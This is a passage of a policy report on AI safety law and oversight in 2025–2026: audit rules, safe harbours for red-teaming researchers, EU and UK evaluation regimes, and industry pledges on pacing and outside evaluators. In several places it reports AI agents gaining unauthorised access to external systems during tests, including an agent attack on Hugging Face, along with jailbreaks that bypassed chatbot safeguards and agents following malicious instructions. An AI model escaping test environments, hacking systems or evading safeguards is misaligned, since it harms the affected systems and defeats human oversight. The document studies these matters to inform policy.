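The second law, AB 1405, regulates audits of whether a company has the internal controls it needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts such an audit in California must be registered. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to publish their procedures, state what they could not examine, and keep the evidence for ten years.

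Auditors may not assess their own work, and an audit firm cannot assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. These rules are sensible protections against conflicts of interest, but they may be hard to follow in AI safety, where many of the best-qualified people have recently worked for a leading laboratory or helped it design its tests.

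Ordinary safety research does not require registration. Someone who looks for ways around a chatbot's safeguards is studying the model, not auditing the company's controls. It is less clear whether academics must register if they examine a company's compliance with its SB 53 framework without being hired to do so. AB 1405 defines an auditor as someone working for a third party, but its ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person". This ambiguity might discourage independent academic work, which the agency could exempt by regulation.

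Fees could be a problem for small non-profits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. The final law allows fees but does not require them to recover the whole cost, so the state could pay part of it.

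Licensed accountants can meet several of the requirements by following their profession's existing standards. This avoids duplicate paperwork and should bring in people who know how to check a company's records. But it does not ensure that the accountants can judge tests of an AI model's biological weapons risks, and it could help large accounting firms take work from specialised safety organisations.

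### New York and federal preemption

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* quoted Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works with legislators, predicting that other states would copy the bill. New York did so with its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

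Large developers in New York will have to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version of the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research. California relies on compute and revenue thresholds to exclude universities, which works while training at that scale remains too expensive for them. New York's exemption would protect them even if such training became affordable.

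A federal law could replace the state rules through preemption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year halt on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump could not repeal state AI laws by himself, but that December he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states.

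Federal AI legislation was still stalled on 10 September 2026, according to MLex (2026), which expected other states to follow California's new audit rules. Newsom and several large companies wanted Congress to set national standards. Attorney General Bonta had opposed three federal attempts to block state AI regulation, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

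Developers reasonably object to different deadlines and definitions in every state, because duplicate reports take up staff time that could go to more useful work. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California's emergency services office accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least roughly as strict. A company that follows the federal rules would then also meet California's incident reporting requirements, even if Congress never overrides the state law.

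## Legal protection, access and public money for safety researchers

SB 53 gives outside researchers more documents to read but no right to test a model. To study most leading systems, they need an account, which the issuing company can close.

AI companies' usage policies often forbid the tests that safety researchers need to run. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, a researcher has to ask it for help and, if it refuses, try to get around the refusal. The company's monitoring software may not distinguish this from a real attack. If the company closes the account, the researcher can't use it for other experiments either.

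### Safe harbour proposals

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts used for public-interest research. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, but it describes the case of an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, explanation or refund, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars.

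The fear of losing an account also affected what people studied. Some researchers chose milder attacks, or tested text instead of more provocative images. Others told only close contacts what they had found. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download and test them without an account.

This is some of the most direct evidence of a chilling effect in AI safety research, but it comes from informal conversations among people who wanted more protection. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged another bias, since they had spoken only to researchers who went ahead with their work. The conversations therefore cannot show how much research the rules prevented entirely.

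Two American laws add to the worry. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted work. The paper gives examples of legal trouble for computer security researchers but none of an AI company suing an academic over a safety test, and account suspensions were the more immediate problem.

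The proposed remedy was a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans. It had two parts:

- **Legal protection.** The company would not sue anyone who followed its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their research as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbade it.
- **Technical protection.** The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an independent review of research proposals and a proper appeal against suspensions, and it could let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for people.

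The company could not be the only judge of whether somebody had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved that judgement for themselves in their existing policies, which mainly covered ordinary security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. In a lawsuit, a court could deal with this by looking at what the person had done, and anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection. False claims are harder to handle in suspensions, since a company may have to decide within minutes whether to cut somebody off. Having universities vouch for accounts would help, but it would favour people with the right connections, a problem Longpre and colleagues had already found in the companies' own access programmes.

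After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although the scope remained somewhat unclear. But no company can promise that a prosecutor will not bring charges. Researchers would need a law or an official policy to protect them from prosecution, especially if their tests might produce images that are illegal to possess.

In March 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of any kind of flaw, and a shared centre to pass reports on to other affected developers. The centre matters because the same flaw can affect several developers' models. In 2023 researchers used open models to find strings of odd-looking text that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Reporting this to only one developer would have left the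 others' users exposed.

### The copyright decision of 2024

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201. Security researchers already had one, and AI researchers asked for another so they could study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output from generative AI. The Library of Congress published the result in *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

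Opponents argued that the request was too broad and premature, and that the researchers had not explained which technical locks they needed to get around. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the research, but that certain prompts might count as getting around a lock. It also accepted academics' statements that the law was having a chilling effect on their work.

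The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, recommended refusing the exemption. She found that the harm came from companies' control of their online platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not fix it. The Librarian agreed. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

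The Register was mostly right about the cause. Suppose a student with an exemption gets a chatbot to produce racist text, and the company closes the student's account. The exemption cannot reopen the account, because it wasn't closed under copyright law. But the student might still want the exemption, because a small risk of a lawsuit matters a lot to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. The Register and the Librarian both thought the subject deserved Congress's attention.

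### What companies and lawmakers have done since

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. As of February 2025, still no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

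California's expert group on frontier AI supported a safe harbour that June. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* quotes the group's finding that companies "disincentivize safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers". Klyman and his co-authors had used nearly the same words a year earlier, so the group was endorsing their argument, not providing independent evidence for it. SB 53, which followed the report, did not include a safe harbour.

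In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes paying people to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. CyberScoop says it builds partly on a 2022 Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026) reports that adopters promise to refrain from legal action, grant researchers limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support them if a third party makes a claim over authorised work.

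The promise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. If a bank adopts the framework for a chatbot built on another company's model, it can authorise tests of the chatbot but cannot waive the model developer's terms. The bank would still have to take the researcher's side in a dispute, which would be some help. The framework's value for safety research therefore depends mainly on whether frontier developers adopt it.

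A government can also take researchers' access away. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that the US Commerce Department had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. Researchers of any nationality who used the models therefore lost access, and a promise from Anthropic not to suspend their accounts would not have helped.

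### Research under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, exempts much research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

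A university that trains a small deceptive model to study deception in its own laboratory should therefore have no duties under the EU AI Act. A commercial chatbot does not become exempt when the university studies it, because under a recital in the Act, other AI systems used in research remain subject to the law. This is good for safety researchers, since the developer's duties still apply to the product they are studying. Researchers must also follow recognised ethical standards and other European law, including privacy law.

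The boundaries are less clear when research leaves the laboratory or has a commercial partner. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* criticises the ambiguity of both the term "sole purpose" and the rules on real-world testing. A hospital and a company might develop a diagnostic system together, publish a study and later sell the system. A generous reading of the exemption could let the company avoid its duties by describing product development as research, while a strict reading could burden the hospital's scientists because their partner hoped to make money.

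Work inside AI companies is even harder to classify. Under the Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use. A company that trains a model and gives it to its engineers to write software has arguably put the model into service, even if no customer sees it. But the company may reply that the engineers are doing research and development, so the model is exempt under Article 2(6). If regulators accepted this argument for every internal use, the exemption would cover some of the most powerful systems. But a company's safety team might have to meet product rules before running an experiment if regulators rejected the argument too readily.

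The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, for example, began in an evaluation, which would normally count as testing before release. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes by accident does not fit this definition well, though it can do just as much damage.

### Outside evaluators in the code of practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties under the Act. They can meet these duties by following the voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that does not sign the code must show that it complies by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

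Signatories must get qualified independent evaluators to assess these models for severe, large-scale risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions: the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the company has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. The second exception is sensible while there are few qualified evaluators, but regulators will have to check that companies made those efforts.

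Evaluators should get much more access than an ordinary account provides. They should be able to see the model's internal activity and written reasoning, and to test versions with the fewest safeguards. Without such a version, an evaluator who sees a model refuse to design a virus cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse. If it has only learned to refuse, someone may find a way around the refusal after release.

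The code also contains a safe harbour for independent evaluators. After a model's release, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access and may not retaliate, legally or technically, when they test the model or publish the results. Evaluators must protect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This is close to what Longpre's group asked for, but it protects only the evaluators the company admits, not everyone with an account.

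Before the code was final, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that outside assessment had to be mandatory to ensure that companies' safety processes were sound. Industry commenters on a draft objected that unrestricted access went far beyond existing practice, and that a report every six months would take engineers away from safety work. The complaint about reports is fair if the model has not changed, but the one about access mostly shows how little access evaluators were getting.

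The rules may also reach more developers than their drafters intended. In a statement included in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. At the prices in the earlier California example, training at the threshold would cost about $14 million. A large academic project could afford that and would then depend on the research exemption. The drafters wanted the Commission to raise the threshold or add other tests.

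On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fines seem to have become public so far, and it is too early to say whether enforcement has improved evaluators' access or only added paperwork.

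### Government institutes and grants

Britain hired its own AI testers without passing an AI law. The government gave a new taskforce £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. By 2025, when it was renamed the AI Security Institute, its budget was roughly £66 million a year. The drafters of the European code cited the institute as an example because it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering higher pay, hiring faster and using its own headhunters. They urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

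Some of the British institute's work makes research easier for everyone else. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, so that university groups do not have to write their own. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute did not name the models, which made the result less useful to anyone choosing between them, but outsiders with ordinary accounts would struggle to make this sort of measurement.

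The American counterpart is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That year, the center's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. They also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on its most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. They didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download its models.

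Public money also pays for research outside government. In July 2025 the British institute opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for work on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The table compares the fund with other public and private funding. The dollar figures for Britain are approximate conversions.

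| Source | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| British institute, annual budget | $90 million | Staff, testing and research |
| Alignment Project, to February 2026 | $36 million | Research grants, with some company money |
| US institute, 2024 | Up to $10 million | Staff, testing and standards |
| US National Science Foundation, 2023 | $10.9 million | Grants for safe machine learning, with some philanthropic money |
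| Open Philanthropy, 2025 call for proposals | $40 million | Research grants |
| Frontier Model Forum fund, 2023 | Over $10 million | Research grants |

These sums cover different periods and purposes, so their total would mean little. The Alignment Project is about five times as large as the 2015 grant programme that Musk's donation paid for, and close in size to Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. Within a decade, one of the American science funders that Russell had doubted in 2014 was paying for safety research, although a private foundation shared the cost.

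Public funds are not always independent of AI companies. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and companies also supply some of its computing power. This is less worrying for mathematical research than for a test of OpenAI's own model, and researchers have some distance from the donor because a government institute makes the awards.

### Access without a legal right

The British institute cannot force a company to give it access to a model, and developers were reportedly slow to provide the early access they promised at Bletchley Park. Most leading companies have since cooperated, but they could stop, and an institute may fear losing access if it publishes a damaging report. The Commission can demand access but has far fewer specialists than its own advisers think it needs.

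Private evaluators are in an even weaker position. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that they are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that in November 2026 Newsom's new expert panel suggested having state officials assign evaluators to companies, which would stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators or dropping critical ones. The panel also recommended licensing evaluators and adding a surcharge to the fees companies pay them, with the proceeds funding the state's public computing cluster.

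Such a system would create steady demand for testing, but a fixed list of tests could leave little demand for new ones. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Hendrix that the available frameworks for evaluating models' hacking abilities "are not fantastic to be honest". Requiring everyone to use them would not improve them. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluators.

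The European code requires companies to keep their safety frameworks at least up to the state of the art, and it recognises new methods that work as well as existing ones or better. If somebody invents a better test, companies will therefore eventually have a reason to use it. But they have little reason to pay for years of work that may fail, especially when their competitors could use the result for free. The Alignment Project and the National Science Foundation can fund that work even if no company is interested in it.

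## The 2026 commitments on pacing, outside evaluators and audits

In 2026 AI agents from several laboratories gained access to external computer systems without authorisation during tests. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed such incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies' earlier pledges had mostly concerned models they were about to release. The companies now made promises about models still in training, and some company heads also asked for laws.

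### The employees' letter and the pauses

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* summarises their demand as "being able to pace the frontier". This was a much smaller demand than the six-month halt the Future of Life Institute had called for in 2023, because a company that is able to slow down can still choose not to. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

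Employees have some power over AI companies because the companies compete to hire them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he uses this competition to spread good practice. In his account, quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi worries that some candidates name a practice only to fit in. The method also works only for practices that people can see before they join.

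In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that two months later the company said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did not quantify the disadvantage. It also said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, which is much the same position as that of the careful laboratory in the race model.

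Anthropic postponed the planned start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and described his company's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security improvements are inadequate in January, but the company itself will judge whether they are.

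In 2023 the laboratories ignored a public call to pause. These two interruptions were narrower than the proposed pause, and each company could end its own at any time. They still show that a leading developer can voluntarily stop valuable work, at least briefly.

### Amodei's essay and the evaluators

Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, and democratic governments to work with the industry on controlling the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI then made the same promise.

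Sam Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, replied on 14 September that pacing meant accepting slower progress than would otherwise be possible, but not stopping. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he thought earlier safety frameworks had focused too much on finished models. Before any large run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that it expects to make a model much more capable, OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the run is safe enough to go ahead.

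Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, disagreed with the calls for pacing. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes his view that a company should not release a product if it is not confident the product is safe. This is sensible advice about products, but it would not have prevented the year's incidents, which happened during tests.

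An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff, whereas an ordinary outside tester usually sees only a nearly finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced Accenture as the company's first partner on 18 September. Accenture is a large consulting firm that helps businesses and governments use AI, so it knows how customers use these systems but also has a commercial interest in their success. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

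On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but they may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

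| Level | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including the biosecurity group SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic has to approve it |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, including METR | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second level |

Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly challenge a redaction, as long as they do not reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a considerable improvement on what Reuters had reported earlier that week, which was that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. The companies had a genuine concern about losing trade secrets, but the same information can be essential for judging risk. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run is useful both to a competitor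 and to someone estimating how capable the model will be.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. Zvi concludes that the promise of employee-like access has not entirely survived "contact with reality", because protecting intellectual property makes such access expensive and awkward.

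The small number of evaluators is also a problem. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow long-established procedures. METR's staff will have to design their own tests while reading many internal documents. They can still find serious problems, but if they don't mention some part of the company, they may just not have had time to look at it.

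### The Joint Commitment

The White House had moved towards testing before the September summit. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models voluntarily for government tests, up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, but Trump worried about weakening America's lead. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorising mandatory licences. In August the administration met the major companies privately to discuss frontier AI rules, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

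On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment. Some reports call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and others the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but both are parts of its title, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* makes clear. The phrase "super intelligence" reflects an order Trump signed the same day telling federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence".

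The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company accepted four duties:

- It will monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It will also make sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
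- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

An audit of controls differs from a test of a model. An auditor can confirm that an alarm goes off whenever an agent tries to leave its test environment, but may not know how often the agent would try. Accountants have checked controls in other industries for decades, so companies could start these audits quickly. Whether a model "behaves as intended" is a research question, though, and a company can have excellent records of tests that miss the danger.

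The agreement, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, sets no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also does not define "robust" controls or specify what auditors should test. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four duties requires anyone to publish their findings, so researchers outside the companies may learn very little. A board committee may also be weak at a company like Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors.

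The signatories added that it might eventually make sense to turn the duties into law. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and set dates, according to a White House statement reported in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
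| Set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | "Will aim" for 31 January 2027 |

In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse cites a report that the deadlines are binding, but notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. As of early December, no deadline had passed. Anthropic had already brought in outside evaluators, though it had made that promise before it signed the Joint Commitment.

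Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in Britain in early December, after two months of talks that King Charles started. They promised to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep people in control. It is unclear whether these principles bind them to anything.

### Ways to make the promises bind

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Hassabis wanted its testing to be adaptable, which would help it avoid outdated tests.

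FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them and can fine them or expel them from the business. It can do this because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. If AI companies copied only the private body, without the law or the supervising agency, a company that disliked a test result could leave. To work like FINRA, Hassabis's body would need a law making membership compulsory and a public agency with enough expertise to notice when the body was too lenient with its members.

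The nuclear industry offers a model that depends more on pressure from other companies. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade plants. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. Operators accept this partly because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

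AI companies have a similar reason to care about one another's mistakes, but nuclear operators also have a powerful regulator. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the reactors kept running until 1987, when the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered a shutdown. The institute keeps its plant reports confidential so that operators will speak frankly. An AI version of the institute might spread good methods among its members quite well but tell academic safety researchers almost nothing.

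Another possibility is to use existing law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that this could give the Joint Commitment some force. The FTC would have a simple case if a company announced that an independent auditor checks its controls but had not hired one, though it would find it much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust". The commission also usually gets an order to stop, rather than a fine, in a first case of deception, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order.

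Enforcing public promises, as California's SB 53 does, also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones. Cato asks whether passing an audit would protect a company from legal action, and what else the government might do to a company that failed. It fears that the executive branch could punish companies with little justification, and cites the export restrictions on Anthropic's models in the summer.

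### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

A company may delay its own model for as long as it likes, but two rivals that agree to delay theirs may break the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers could argue that the agreement denied them better products and kept prices high. They can sue for three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the clearest cases.

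Good intentions are a poor defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to decide for themselves that competition is harmful. An agreement by AI companies to stop racing because the race is dangerous would rest on a similar argument.

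The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour, or developing a common test that each company can use as it likes, probably carries little risk. Agreeing on a release date or a limit on training is much riskier, but the race model suggests that companies sometimes need a joint limit.

Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start giving the public confidence in its safety. He was right about safety cases and outside auditors, which a company can adopt alone. But one company cannot by itself create shared standards, which OpenAI called for in November so that progress could continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

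Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an antitrust exemption. An exemption could let companies agree on safety limits without fear of lawsuits, but a broad one could also let them agree to keep prices high or shut out new competitors. A sensible version would cover only specified safety measures, require the companies to publish what they agreed, and expire after a few years. Congress could instead impose the limits itself, so that companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement among themselves. Antitrust law lets companies lobby together for such a law.

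### Calls for national rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September. It also wanted international standards that would give countries shared definitions of good evidence and adequate safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. This was a change from two years earlier, when the company opposed SB 1047.

In its November essay, OpenAI suggested requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models pass certain capability levels. It thought perplexity, along with other tests, was the most promising basis for these levels. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of -log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or part of a word that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity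 of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely words.

Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, but two laboratories would get comparable results only if they used the same test text and counted words in the same way. Perplexity is also a weak indicator of what a model can do after further training or with access to other software. OpenAI's criterion for passing the first level would be whether people can still monitor the model, and this would create demand for research on monitoring.

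Amodei had asked for compulsory testing even before the September essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his proposal that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw dangerous models, much as aviation officials inspect aircraft. In the second part of "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 30 November, he proposed a law for frontier developers only. It would contain these rules:

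- Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models, and officials could stop a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
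- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, and an agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt.
- Officials could block a model that reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period addresses the employees' concern about automated AI research. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 180 days and would normally use each one immediately to help build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay that use by a third to half of the cycle, while the 14-day wait that Anthropic is now trying voluntarily would delay it by about 8%.

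Amodei's list goes well beyond SB 1047, under which companies would have judged their own models, and it needs a much stronger regulator than the United States has. He suggested that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could set the capability levels, but did not propose values. The center would need many more specialists to decide whether a company's safety work had kept up with its models. Zvi supports much of the plan but doubts that risk reports and audits would have "teeth". He says Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

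Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they followed the rules. This would be less convenient for Anthropic than a single national standard that replaced state laws and protected companies from lawsuits.

None of these proposals had become federal law by early December. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January lapses and must be reintroduced. OpenAI backed a proposal named FRONTIER in September, and Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills as ways to restrain China. The next Congress will have a Democratic majority, and people have started trying to influence its agenda. In December, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates asked Congress for a separate AI regulator, compulsory safety disclosures and rules for major developers.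 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had already urged the White House to set security standards for autonomous agents.

### Who should control the pace

The Cato Institute considers the Joint Commitment a good alternative to detailed regulation because companies can change their controls as the technology changes, and can hire a specialised auditor without waiting for the government to license one. If something goes wrong, the auditor's work may also help a court decide whether the company was careless. But Cato points out that a new laboratory that had not signed would have no obligations under it, and that smaller companies had no part in writing rules that courts might later apply to them.

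The case for flexibility is good as long as nobody knows the best way to audit an AI company. It is a weaker reason to let companies choose whether to be audited at all, because a law could require an audit and leave the methods open.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants public oversight. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published by the Brookings Institution, he emphasises that laboratories need to make decisions in the public interest. Better information inside a company does not guarantee this. A board could learn from an excellent report that a model puts other people at risk and still release the model because it would be profitable.

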